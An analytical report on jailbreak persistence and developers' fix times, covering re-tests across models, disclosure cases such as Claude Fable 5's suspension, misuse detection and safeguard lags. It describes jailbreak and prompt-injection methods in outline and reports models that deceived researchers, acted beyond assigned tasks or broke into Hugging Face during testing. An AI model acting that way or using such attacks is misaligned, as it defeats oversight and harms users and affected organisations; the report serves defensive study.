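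The jailbreak succeeded on nearly every request with several older and open-weight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and all the DeepSeek models, but never with Anthropic's newer Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. It worked on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 99.4% of the time without reasoning and 23.5% with it. It worked on the successor, Kimi K3, about 20% of the time without reasoning and never with it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests without reasoning and 19 with it. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash did better but still gave some fully harmful answers.

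Most models received each of the 179 requests only once. Zero successes in 179 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7%, so the test can't show that the best models were immune, although they were certainly much safer than the worst.

The re-test can't show how quickly anyone fixed the jailbreak, because it compares model generations that were all tested at about the same time after the jailbreak was found. The newer Anthropic models may have resisted it because of a patch, better general training, or classifiers built before its discovery. Timing a patch would require running the same requests on the same model at short intervals, starting before the developer received the report.

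The jailbreak still worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2026, so its persistence on that model is a censored observation, with no known end date. An outsider who looked only at Anthropic's newest models would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak no longer worked. Exposure continues for as long as a developer keeps selling a vulnerable version, although an older model may also have less dangerous knowledge to extract.

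The Grok models show the clearest sign of a patch. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when the finder first tried this jailbreak, between September and November 2025, but the Grok models resisted much more often in the later tests. This suggests that xAI added safeguards to models already on sale, though the company has not confirmed it and had sent only an automated reply to the report of the jailbreak. The change could have come at any time in the months between the two sets of tests.

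### Dead prompts and living methods

The tests of shared prompts and the test on 23 models all reuse fixed wording, but an attacker who knows how a prompt was made can make another. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared fixed prompts with newly generated ones on the three GPT-3.5 versions that Shen and colleagues had used. For each question, one attack tried 24 fixed prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, and the other generated new prompts, with up to 25 attempts.

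| GPT-3.5 version | At least one of 24 fixed prompts worked | At least one newly generated prompt worked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 77.2% | Over 80% |
| June 2023 | 66.1% | Over 80% |
| November 2023 | 51.3% | 81.0% |

The fixed prompts' success rate fell by a third in eight months, while the success rate of the method that generated new prompts barely fell. On the November version, this method needed only about four attempts on average for the questions where it succeeded.

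The difference is larger for the more dangerous questions. On the November version, the fixed prompts worked on 10% of the questions about illegal activity and the newly generated ones on 60%. For fraud, the figures were 6.7% and 66.7%. Much of the fixed prompts' remaining 51.3% success rate came from questions on topics such as legal and financial advice, which the model often answered even without a jailbreak.

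Takemoto's 51.3% and the 10.3% that Shen and colleagues found on the same version measure different things. The 10.3% is the average success rate for a single use of a single prompt, so it describes someone who copies a prompt at random and tries it once. The 51.3% is the share of questions answered when any of 24 prompts worked, so it describes someone who works through a list.

A developer can block a fixed prompt by recognising its wording, which OpenAI seems to have done by November 2023. To block a method, it has to recognise what all the method's prompts have in common, including those nobody has written yet. Old methods can stay useful for a long time, as FAR.AI's success with recombined jailbreaks showed.

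Attack methods do weaken, though. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested an attack method on leading models in May 2026, disclosed it to developers, and later tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it was much less effective but still partly worked. This result is more recent than Takemoto's and more encouraging for defenders, but it can't separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the new model's stronger general safeguards.

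### What a persistence half-life can mean

The best early data don't fit a single half-life, which would have made it easier to forecast when jailbreaks expire. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the 55 shared prompts fell from 68.5% to 10.3% in 250 days. At a constant rate of decay, the half-life would be about 91 days and the success rate in June would have been 31%, but it was 67%.

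Most of these prompts failed together when OpenAI changed the model. The risk that a given prompt stops working is therefore close to zero on most days and very high on a few. A true half-life assumes that this risk is constant, which is a poor assumption here. How long jailbreaks keep working against one developer's models also depends heavily on how often it replaces its default model. Two companies with equally good safeguards in development could have very different half-lives if one releases an update every month and the other twice a year.

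A jailbreak can also start working again after it has stopped, as some may have done when GPT-3.5 became easier to break in January 2024. A survival curve cannot show this, but the spot checks with known jailbreaks described earlier would.

Re-testing also requires a rule for when a prompt counts as dead. Under the 10% threshold, a prompt that works 5% of the time is dead, but an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A single re-test is also unreliable, because the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) repeated each prompt ten times and found that nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across those runs.

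The choice of judge can matter even more than the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a simple keyword check, but 2.7% according to an AI judge with detailed instructions. A research group that switched from the first method to the second between two rounds of testing would report that the attack had almost stopped working, even if the model hadn't changed.

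Comparing successive editions of a benchmark carries a similar risk. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. Safeguards may well have improved, but the result also depends on which systems, requests and judge each edition used. Running the new edition on the old models would show how much of the fall comes from better safeguards.

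With these conditions fixed, a persistence half-life can be defined clearly, if narrowly, as the time by which half of a named set of prompts has fallen below a stated success rate on the version that users get by default. For the shared prompts of 2023, that was probably a little under a year. The figure is most relevant to novices, who depend on prompts that other people have written, and has little bearing on attackers who can write their own. No study has followed a group of methods long enough for half of them to fail, so only a minimum half-life is known for methods so far.

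## From report to fix

A re-test can show that a jailbreak has stopped working, but calculating the time to fix requires the dates of both the report and the fix. Few cases have both dates. Those that do come mainly from company announcements and finders' press releases, and most involve ordinary security flaws in AI products, which are often easier to fix than jailbreaks.

### The cases with two dates

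The quickest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to look for security flaws in such products, and CAISI found two. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

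Users were exposed for longer than the one day the fix took. CAISI was testing the released product, and at first it thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI gives no date for the discovery or the report. ChatGPT Agent came out in July and OpenAI published its account on 12 September, so the flaws could have been open for up to about two months before the fix.

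Two other cases come from security companies. Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025 and says OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. In June 2026, Zenity told OpenAI about AgentForger, an attack in which a hidden AI agent works for the attacker. SecurityWeek contributor Townsend reports that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and had fixed the problem four days after Zenity's report.

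The fourth case, Claude Fable 5, is the only jailbreak of the four.

| Case | Report | Remedy | Time to fix | What the remedy fixed | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | Between July and September 2025 | Within one business day | Up to one business day | Two security flaws | OpenAI's own account |
| ChatGPT agent mode (Aurascape) | 4 August 2025 | By 18 August 2025 | Up to 14 days | A security flaw | The finder announced the patch |
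| AgentForger (Zenity) | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days | A security flaw | No outside check known |
| Claude Fable 5 (Amazon) | Between 9 and 12 June 2026 | 12 June (suspension) or 1 July (new classifier) | Up to 3 days, or 19 to 22 days | A jailbreak | Anthropic; CAISI tested the new safeguards |

The median time from report to fix in these cases is about nine days, taking each upper limit and counting Fable 5 as fixed on 1 July. This figure means little because it mixes two kinds of problem, and because both OpenAI and the finders had reason to publicise quick repairs. A slow repair usually becomes public only if the finder complains.

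Counting in business days also understates how long attackers have to exploit a flaw, since they can work at weekends. Zenity reported AgentForger on a Thursday and OpenAI fixed it the following Monday, which is two business days but four days of exposure.

The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 could have supplied a much better sample. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product's code, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. If OpenAI had published the date of each report and repair, outsiders could have compared how long the three kinds of fix took at one company.

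Jailbreaks also fall outside the main system for recording software flaws, which gives each flaw a public catalogue number called a CVE. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of technical flaws within three business days, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and refers people to other channels. Researchers can therefore look up when a company disclosed a software flaw, such as one in its browser, but they have no equivalent catalogue for jailbreaks.

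### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic but doesn't give the date.

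Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, but cited a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

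Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The formal order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 went offline at about 10 p.m.

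The government's complaint was partly about speed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but it had dismissed the finding as isolated.

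Anthropic replied that there was little to fix. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, all eight other models Anthropic lists could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

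In response, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about what a jailbreak of such a capable model might produce next. Anthropic's tests are good evidence on the first point but weaker on the second, because Fable 5 might have outperformed the other models on a harder target.

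Part of Amazon's finding also looks like a real failure by Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's list, published in July, includes exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The code in Amazon's report may have been harmless, since so many models could write it, but the safeguards had let through a type of code they were meant to stop.

Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. This outage does not measure Anthropic's time to fix, because much of the period was spent on negotiation. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had been meeting the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and other senior officials.

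Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to a selected group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so its early return can't have depended on Fable 5's new classifier. Officials seem to have trusted those users more than the general public.

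When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, his letter cited Anthropic's steps to address the risks and its agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and substantial computing power. None of this was needed to block one jailbreak, though Anthropic may have had to do it to get the model back on sale.

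The same events give several intervals, depending on where the clock starts and stops.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon tells Anthropic, 9 to 12 June | Anthropic suspends access, 12 June | Up to 3 days |
| Amazon tells Anthropic, 9 to 12 June | Anthropic finishes the new classifier, by 30 June | Unknown, at most 21 days |
| Amazon tells Anthropic, 9 to 12 June | The new classifier reaches users, 1 July | 19 to 22 days |
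| Government issues the order, 12 June | Government lifts the controls, 30 June | 18 days |
| Anthropic suspends access, 12 June | Anthropic restores access, 1 July | 19 days |

The second interval would be the most informative about Anthropic's engineering, but the least is known about it. Anthropic might have had a working classifier within two days and spent the rest of the time on tests and talks, or it might have finished the classifier on the last day.

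The jailbreak worked on a public model for at most about three and a half days, much less time than the outage lasted, because nobody outside could use Fable 5 after the suspension. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed online. If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who wanted only what Amazon had obtained could have got it from another model throughout.

### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic trained the new classifier in close cooperation with the government. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions of the technique, which an attacker would try next.

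According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The verdict is awkward for the government, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. CAISI's testing is also better verification than GPT-5.5 got, because the UK institute could not check that model's final fix. But Anthropic does not state whether CAISI repeated Amazon's attack, so the date of a verified fix is still unknown.

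The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but promises to reduce the number over time. Any record of fix times should include this side effect, because a developer can stop almost any jailbreak within an hour by blocking the whole subject. If the developer then spends six weeks writing a narrower filter, the public is protected within an hour, but legitimate users wait six weeks. The record should therefore include both the date of the initial block and the date the narrower filter replaced it.

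Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities, so some users may still get the answer that the fix was meant to stop. By Anthropic's reasoning this does little harm, since the company wants to restrict only the abilities that weaker models lack. But it fits poorly with the government's stated aim of fixing the jailbreak.

### Reports without a confirmed fix

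Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, but there is no confirmed date for a fix. The company sent only an automatic reply, even though the email went to the address its own bounty rules give for problems with its models. Grok models resisted the jailbreak better in later tests, but an outsider can't tell whether the report contributed to that.

The start date can also be hard to establish at Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools built into its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't describe the method that produced it. Another form, for unlawful content, carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

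Not replying to a report may also protect a company legally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that written records of a model's risks could later help people suing a developer to prove negligence. That gives companies a reason not to record when they learned of a jailbreak, though there is no evidence that this is why xAI failed to reply.

A company's statement that it has fixed a flaw can also be unreliable. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One of the two was called Inception. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, a security researcher who had worked with CERT staff told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that affected Claude, and the company marked them "resolved".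 Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, the researcher tried Inception again with the same prompts and found that it still worked.

This is one researcher's account, and it does not establish that the jailbreak gave access to anything Anthropic's stronger classifiers protect. "Resolved" may have meant only that the ticket was closed. If this is the Inception jailbreak in CERT's note, it still worked more than a year after publication. A database that used the company's "resolved" label as the end date would record a fix that, on the researcher's evidence, had failed or never happened.

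### Noticing misuse and acting on it

Researchers who find a jailbreak usually want the developer to know. Criminals do not, so the developer has to notice the misuse before it can do anything about it. The delay then has two parts:

*delay = time to notice + time to act*

Time to notice runs from the first misuse to the day the developer learns of it. Time to act runs from that day until the remedy.

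Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a serious case from 2025. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into attacking about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It told the public on 13 November.

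The time to act was therefore up to ten days, depending on the account. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so the time to notice is unknown, although it was long enough for some break-ins to succeed. The two months between detection and the public announcement count toward neither time. Dating the remedy by the announcement would make the response look about six times as slow.

The abuse of Grok's image editing was easy to notice because much of it was public. In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January. French ministers had reported the images to prosecutors by 2 January. X limited the image tools to paying users on 9 January and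 announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes on 14 January.

| | Espionage with Claude Code | Image abuse with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse began | No public date | Late December 2025 |
| Developer aware | Mid-September 2025 | By 2 January 2026 at the latest |
| First remedy | Account bans over the next ten days | 9 January, paying users only |
| Stronger remedy | New detection tools, undated | 14 January, block on certain edits |
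| Time to notice | Unknown | A few days at most |
| Time to act | Up to ten days | At least 7 days, then at least 12 |

At an estimated 270,000 images a day, even one day's delay mattered. The change of 9 January left the ability in place for anyone who paid. Later in January, Reuters reporters still got Grok to make sexualised images of people, despite telling it that those people had not consented. The abuse may therefore not have ended with the announcement on 14 January.

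Better monitoring would have helped little with Grok, because the harmful images were already public, but it matters a great deal when misuse is secret. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. When staff learn of a jailbreak, they can search that data for earlier uses. If they learn of it 40 days after its first use and the company has deleted everything older than 30 days, the records from the first ten days are gone and nobody can date the first misuse.

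Monitoring can sometimes catch attackers before they have a working jailbreak. Late in the UK institute's 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards, the institute's experts set off many warnings while developing each universal attack. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them, but with bans on, it would probably have noticed and removed a real attacker before the attack was ready. Monitoring works only if the company acts on the warnings, and an attacker with many spare accounts would last longer.

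### Repairing a whole class of attack

In 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers could rely less on perfect safeguards if they became good at repairing broken ones. Their method starts with one example of a new jailbreak. A language model writes many variations on it, and the developer trains a safety classifier to block them. After seeing only one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15.

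A 240-fold cut would reduce an attack's success rate from 48% to 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut would reduce it to about 3%. At 3%, someone who could try the attack fifty times would probably still succeed at least once, so account bans would matter even after a good repair.

The experiment measured how much evidence a repair needs, not how many days it takes. Peng and colleagues gave the classifier an example of the jailbreak, so no time was spent noticing it, and no company had to decide whether it was serious. In the Fable 5 case, those two steps seem to have caused more trouble than the classifier.

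Developers have since built parts of such a system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that looks for weaknesses in the AI agent in OpenAI's web browser that would let someone hijack it, so that the company can patch them before criminals find them. The regularly updated commercial classifier described earlier relies on live monitoring to spot new attacks. Both are meant to help developers notice new attacks sooner as well as respond to them sooner.

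After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming the severity. This promise does not limit how long confirmation can take, so Anthropic could keep it by taking a week to confirm that a jailbreak was severe and then responding within an hour.

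Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They dispute this, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Google's position has some merit, because making a model resist attacks that nobody has seen yet may well take years. Even Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks allows for some that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. The self-training detector described earlier missed most attacks of unfamiliar kinds.

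But that is a poor reason to refuse reports of observed attacks. A classifier can block a known method while the longer work continues, as Anthropic's did within about three weeks. Google could also make ordinary repairs, since FAR.AI got past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards with kinds of attack that other companies already blocked.

### A public record of fix times

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to take reports of jailbreaks all year. It would grade them by common rules and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearing house would then pay the finder from a fund the developers supply, and regularly publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

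They model this on the CERT Coordination Center. Its 2025 note on Inception, a jailbreak affecting several companies, shows that an outside body can already publish this kind of flaw. In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends them.

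CNAS proposed a government version in June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from different companies and assess the danger. That assessment would determine the response, which could range from a patch to a suspension. The two bodies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

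The government plan is stronger on testing. Reproducing the variants would reveal whether a patch had blocked only one wording, and officials would have had their own assessment of the Amazon report before deciding how to respond. However, CNAS would have the agencies authorise public disclosure and does not ask them to publish fix times. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan would make those times public. The two plans could be combined, with government testers checking the fixes and an independent body publishing the dates.

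Fix times would need careful rules for calculating them, because companies would have a reason to make them look good. Suppose a developer receives ten reports, fixes four of them in two days each and ignores the other six. If the clearing house counts only completed fixes, the developer's median time to fix is two days, even though six of the ten jailbreaks are still open. The unfixed cases have to stay in the calculation as censored observations, and the published figures should show how many there are and how long they have been open.

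Developers might also mark reports as resolved too soon or block far too many harmless requests. An outside re-test would catch reports closed too soon, and counting wrongly blocked requests before and after the fix would reveal overblocking. Neither check requires publishing the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an older custom in software of waiting a few months before publishing a report. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in about three months, so an embargo of that length could end after many users had moved to another model. The clearing house could publish a report's date and severity much sooner and withhold the details, since the date alone is of almost no use to an attacker.

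Most importantly, a public registry of jailbreaks would have to measure the time to a fix from when it receives a report, not from when the developer acknowledges the report. Otherwise, companies that acknowledge reports would accumulate long public lists of jailbreaks, while a company that never replied would have a clean record.

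## From capability test to matching safeguard

Mitigation lag, the time from the first evidence of a dangerous ability to a matching safeguard, starts before anyone reports a jailbreak. Outsiders can estimate it from developers' dated public documents, mainly safety policies, announcements about capability thresholds, and system cards. But developers decide what these documents include and when to publish them.

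### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. All twelve policies include safeguards against misuse, but those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so nobody can tell when a stronger safeguard became due for these companies' models.

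OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, it rates a model High if the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It rates a model Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a threat from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only the goal.

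OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a High model before the company deploys it, and for a Critical model during development as well, even if the company never plans to release it. The company can therefore keep a High model in-house for months without the safeguards required for deployment and still comply. A Critical model needs its safeguards from the day it reaches the threshold.

No test measures these abilities directly, since nobody can ask a novice to build a weapon. Developers use substitute tests, each with an indicative pass mark, and then decide whether a model has reached the threshold. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra. Sol beat the pass mark on two of the four biology tests for the High level and missed it on the other two, once by less than a percentage point. OpenAI still rated it High, which was the cautious choice. The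 date a model reaches a threshold is therefore the date the developer decides it has, and an outsider can't work that out from the scores.

### Four cases with dates

The table lists two biology cases from 2025 and two cyber cases from 2026, all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | First evidence of the ability | Threshold declared | Safeguard in use | Outside test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
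| OpenAI, biology | April 2025, virology test of o3 | July 2025, ChatGPT Agent rated High | July 2025 | AISI, from May 2025 |
| Anthropic, biology | Not established at launch | May 2025, as a precaution for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Bounty and public demonstration of prototypes, by February 2025 |
| Anthropic, cyber | By April 2026; staff used Claude Mythos from 24 February | April 2026, restricted preview | 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | AISI, unfinished at release |
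| OpenAI, cyber | Early August 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 6 August, not ruled out; 1 September, met | 3 September 2026 | Four private organisations, before release |

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat most expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology in July, two to four months after that outside test result.

OpenAI had started work on the safeguards before it declared the threshold. AISI had been attacking prototypes since May, and in June the company described the steps it was taking as its models approached the High level. The lag could also be measured from before April, since earlier in 2025 OpenAI had described unprotected versions of deep research, its research tool, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

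This interval starts with o3 and ends with ChatGPT Agent. o3 was already on sale in April, and ChatGPT Agent's rating doesn't show what protection o3 had in the meantime. The virology test also measures a narrower ability than the threshold describes. A model that answers hard questions better than experts might well help a novice, but the novice still has to carry out the advice in a laboratory. OpenAI could reasonably have treated the April result as a warning rather than proof.

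Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards already in place, so there was no lag for the public. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold requiring those safeguards. It could apply them at release because it had been testing prototype classifiers on an older model for months.

### Waiting instead of exposure

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months later. It opened a restricted preview to selected partners in April. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use.

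The lag from 24 February to 9 June was 105 days. The public had no access then, so public exposure was zero and Anthropic waited the whole time. As with the invented Heron 2, an immediate release would have exposed the public for the whole lag, so a table of lags should also record who had access.

The 105 days are also a poor estimate of how long the safeguards took to build. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and moving them earlier might have shortened the wait. Mythos 5 may differ from the version staff used in February, in which case Anthropic spent part of the time improving the model.

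The dates for Astra are more precise because OpenAI announced each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

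The lag is 28 days if measured from OpenAI's first conclusion on 6 August, or two days if measured from its declaration on 1 September. The longer figure is fairer, since OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards as soon as it suspected the ability. Astra may have had the ability for some time before anyone tested for it, so 28 days is a minimum.

The outside evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was weaker than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's experts supervised the model, without giving it any ideas, while it looked for unknown flaws in a hardened browser. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The security lab Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared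 with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Both results can be right because the targets and the effort differed. But if Irregular had been the only tester, OpenAI would have had much less reason to declare the threshold on 1 September, and this row of the table might have a later start date for the same model.

### Staged release

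Developers can also shorten the wait by releasing a model to different groups at different times. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue, a wider programme for vetted defenders, to follow. OpenAI had told reporters in August that it was slowing the release to add safety measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

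Under default access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. On authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. In practice, the model's dangerous ability was largely limited to users with Daybreak Blue access, so a record of safeguards needs a separate row for each group of users.

Staged release relies on the developer's checks of who its users are. Someone who took over a vetted defender's account would not need a jailbreak for most of this work, so time to break measured on the default version would be of little use in assessing that risk. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Some limits remain even with that access. In a separate test of arbitrary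 cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

Some of the speed comes from accepting safeguards that wrongly block more legitimate users. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI says it expects Astra's safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

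A developer avoids the wait if it already has suitable safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at the same levels as the GPT-5.6 models and released them with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 in July. If the ratings are right, the lag for both GPT-6 models is zero.

The time a developer has to prepare depends on the domain. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September, six to seven months later. In biology, its models first reached High in July 2025 and were still at that level in November 2026, so the interval there is at least 16 months. OpenAI has already started preparing for Critical biology, with four detailed threat scenarios and a workshop for 25 scientists and biosecurity experts.

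### Delays with other causes

A long wait doesn't always mean that a safeguard against misuse was late. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

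These are problems of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, so better filters on users' requests would not have solved them. OpenAI released the next version 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, publishing the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Counting those 75 days as time spent on misuse safeguards would attribute the delay to the wrong cause.

Even the 28 days before Astra's release had more than one cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, and it believes they would have prevented the break-in. It paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. During August it was therefore working to prevent both attackers from misusing Astra and the model from acting without permission. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of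 these problems determined the release date.

A matching safeguard can also get worse, as it did with GPT-6.2. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber, like its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals for high-risk requests after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks decline. A table of dates would not distinguish this release from one whose safeguards had improved.

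### Whether waiting does harm

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model from the public can also be risky. It describes a hypothetical company that uses a new model internally to develop the next one. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, or that serve only a few people, it could pass them on to its successor. Safety tests before public release would then come too late, because the goals would already have been passed on inside the company.

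The essay also argues that a long delay is harmful because it leaves a powerful tool in few hands and gives outside researchers and the public less time to understand what AI can do before the next advance. It tentatively recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow down development and internal use. By that standard, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

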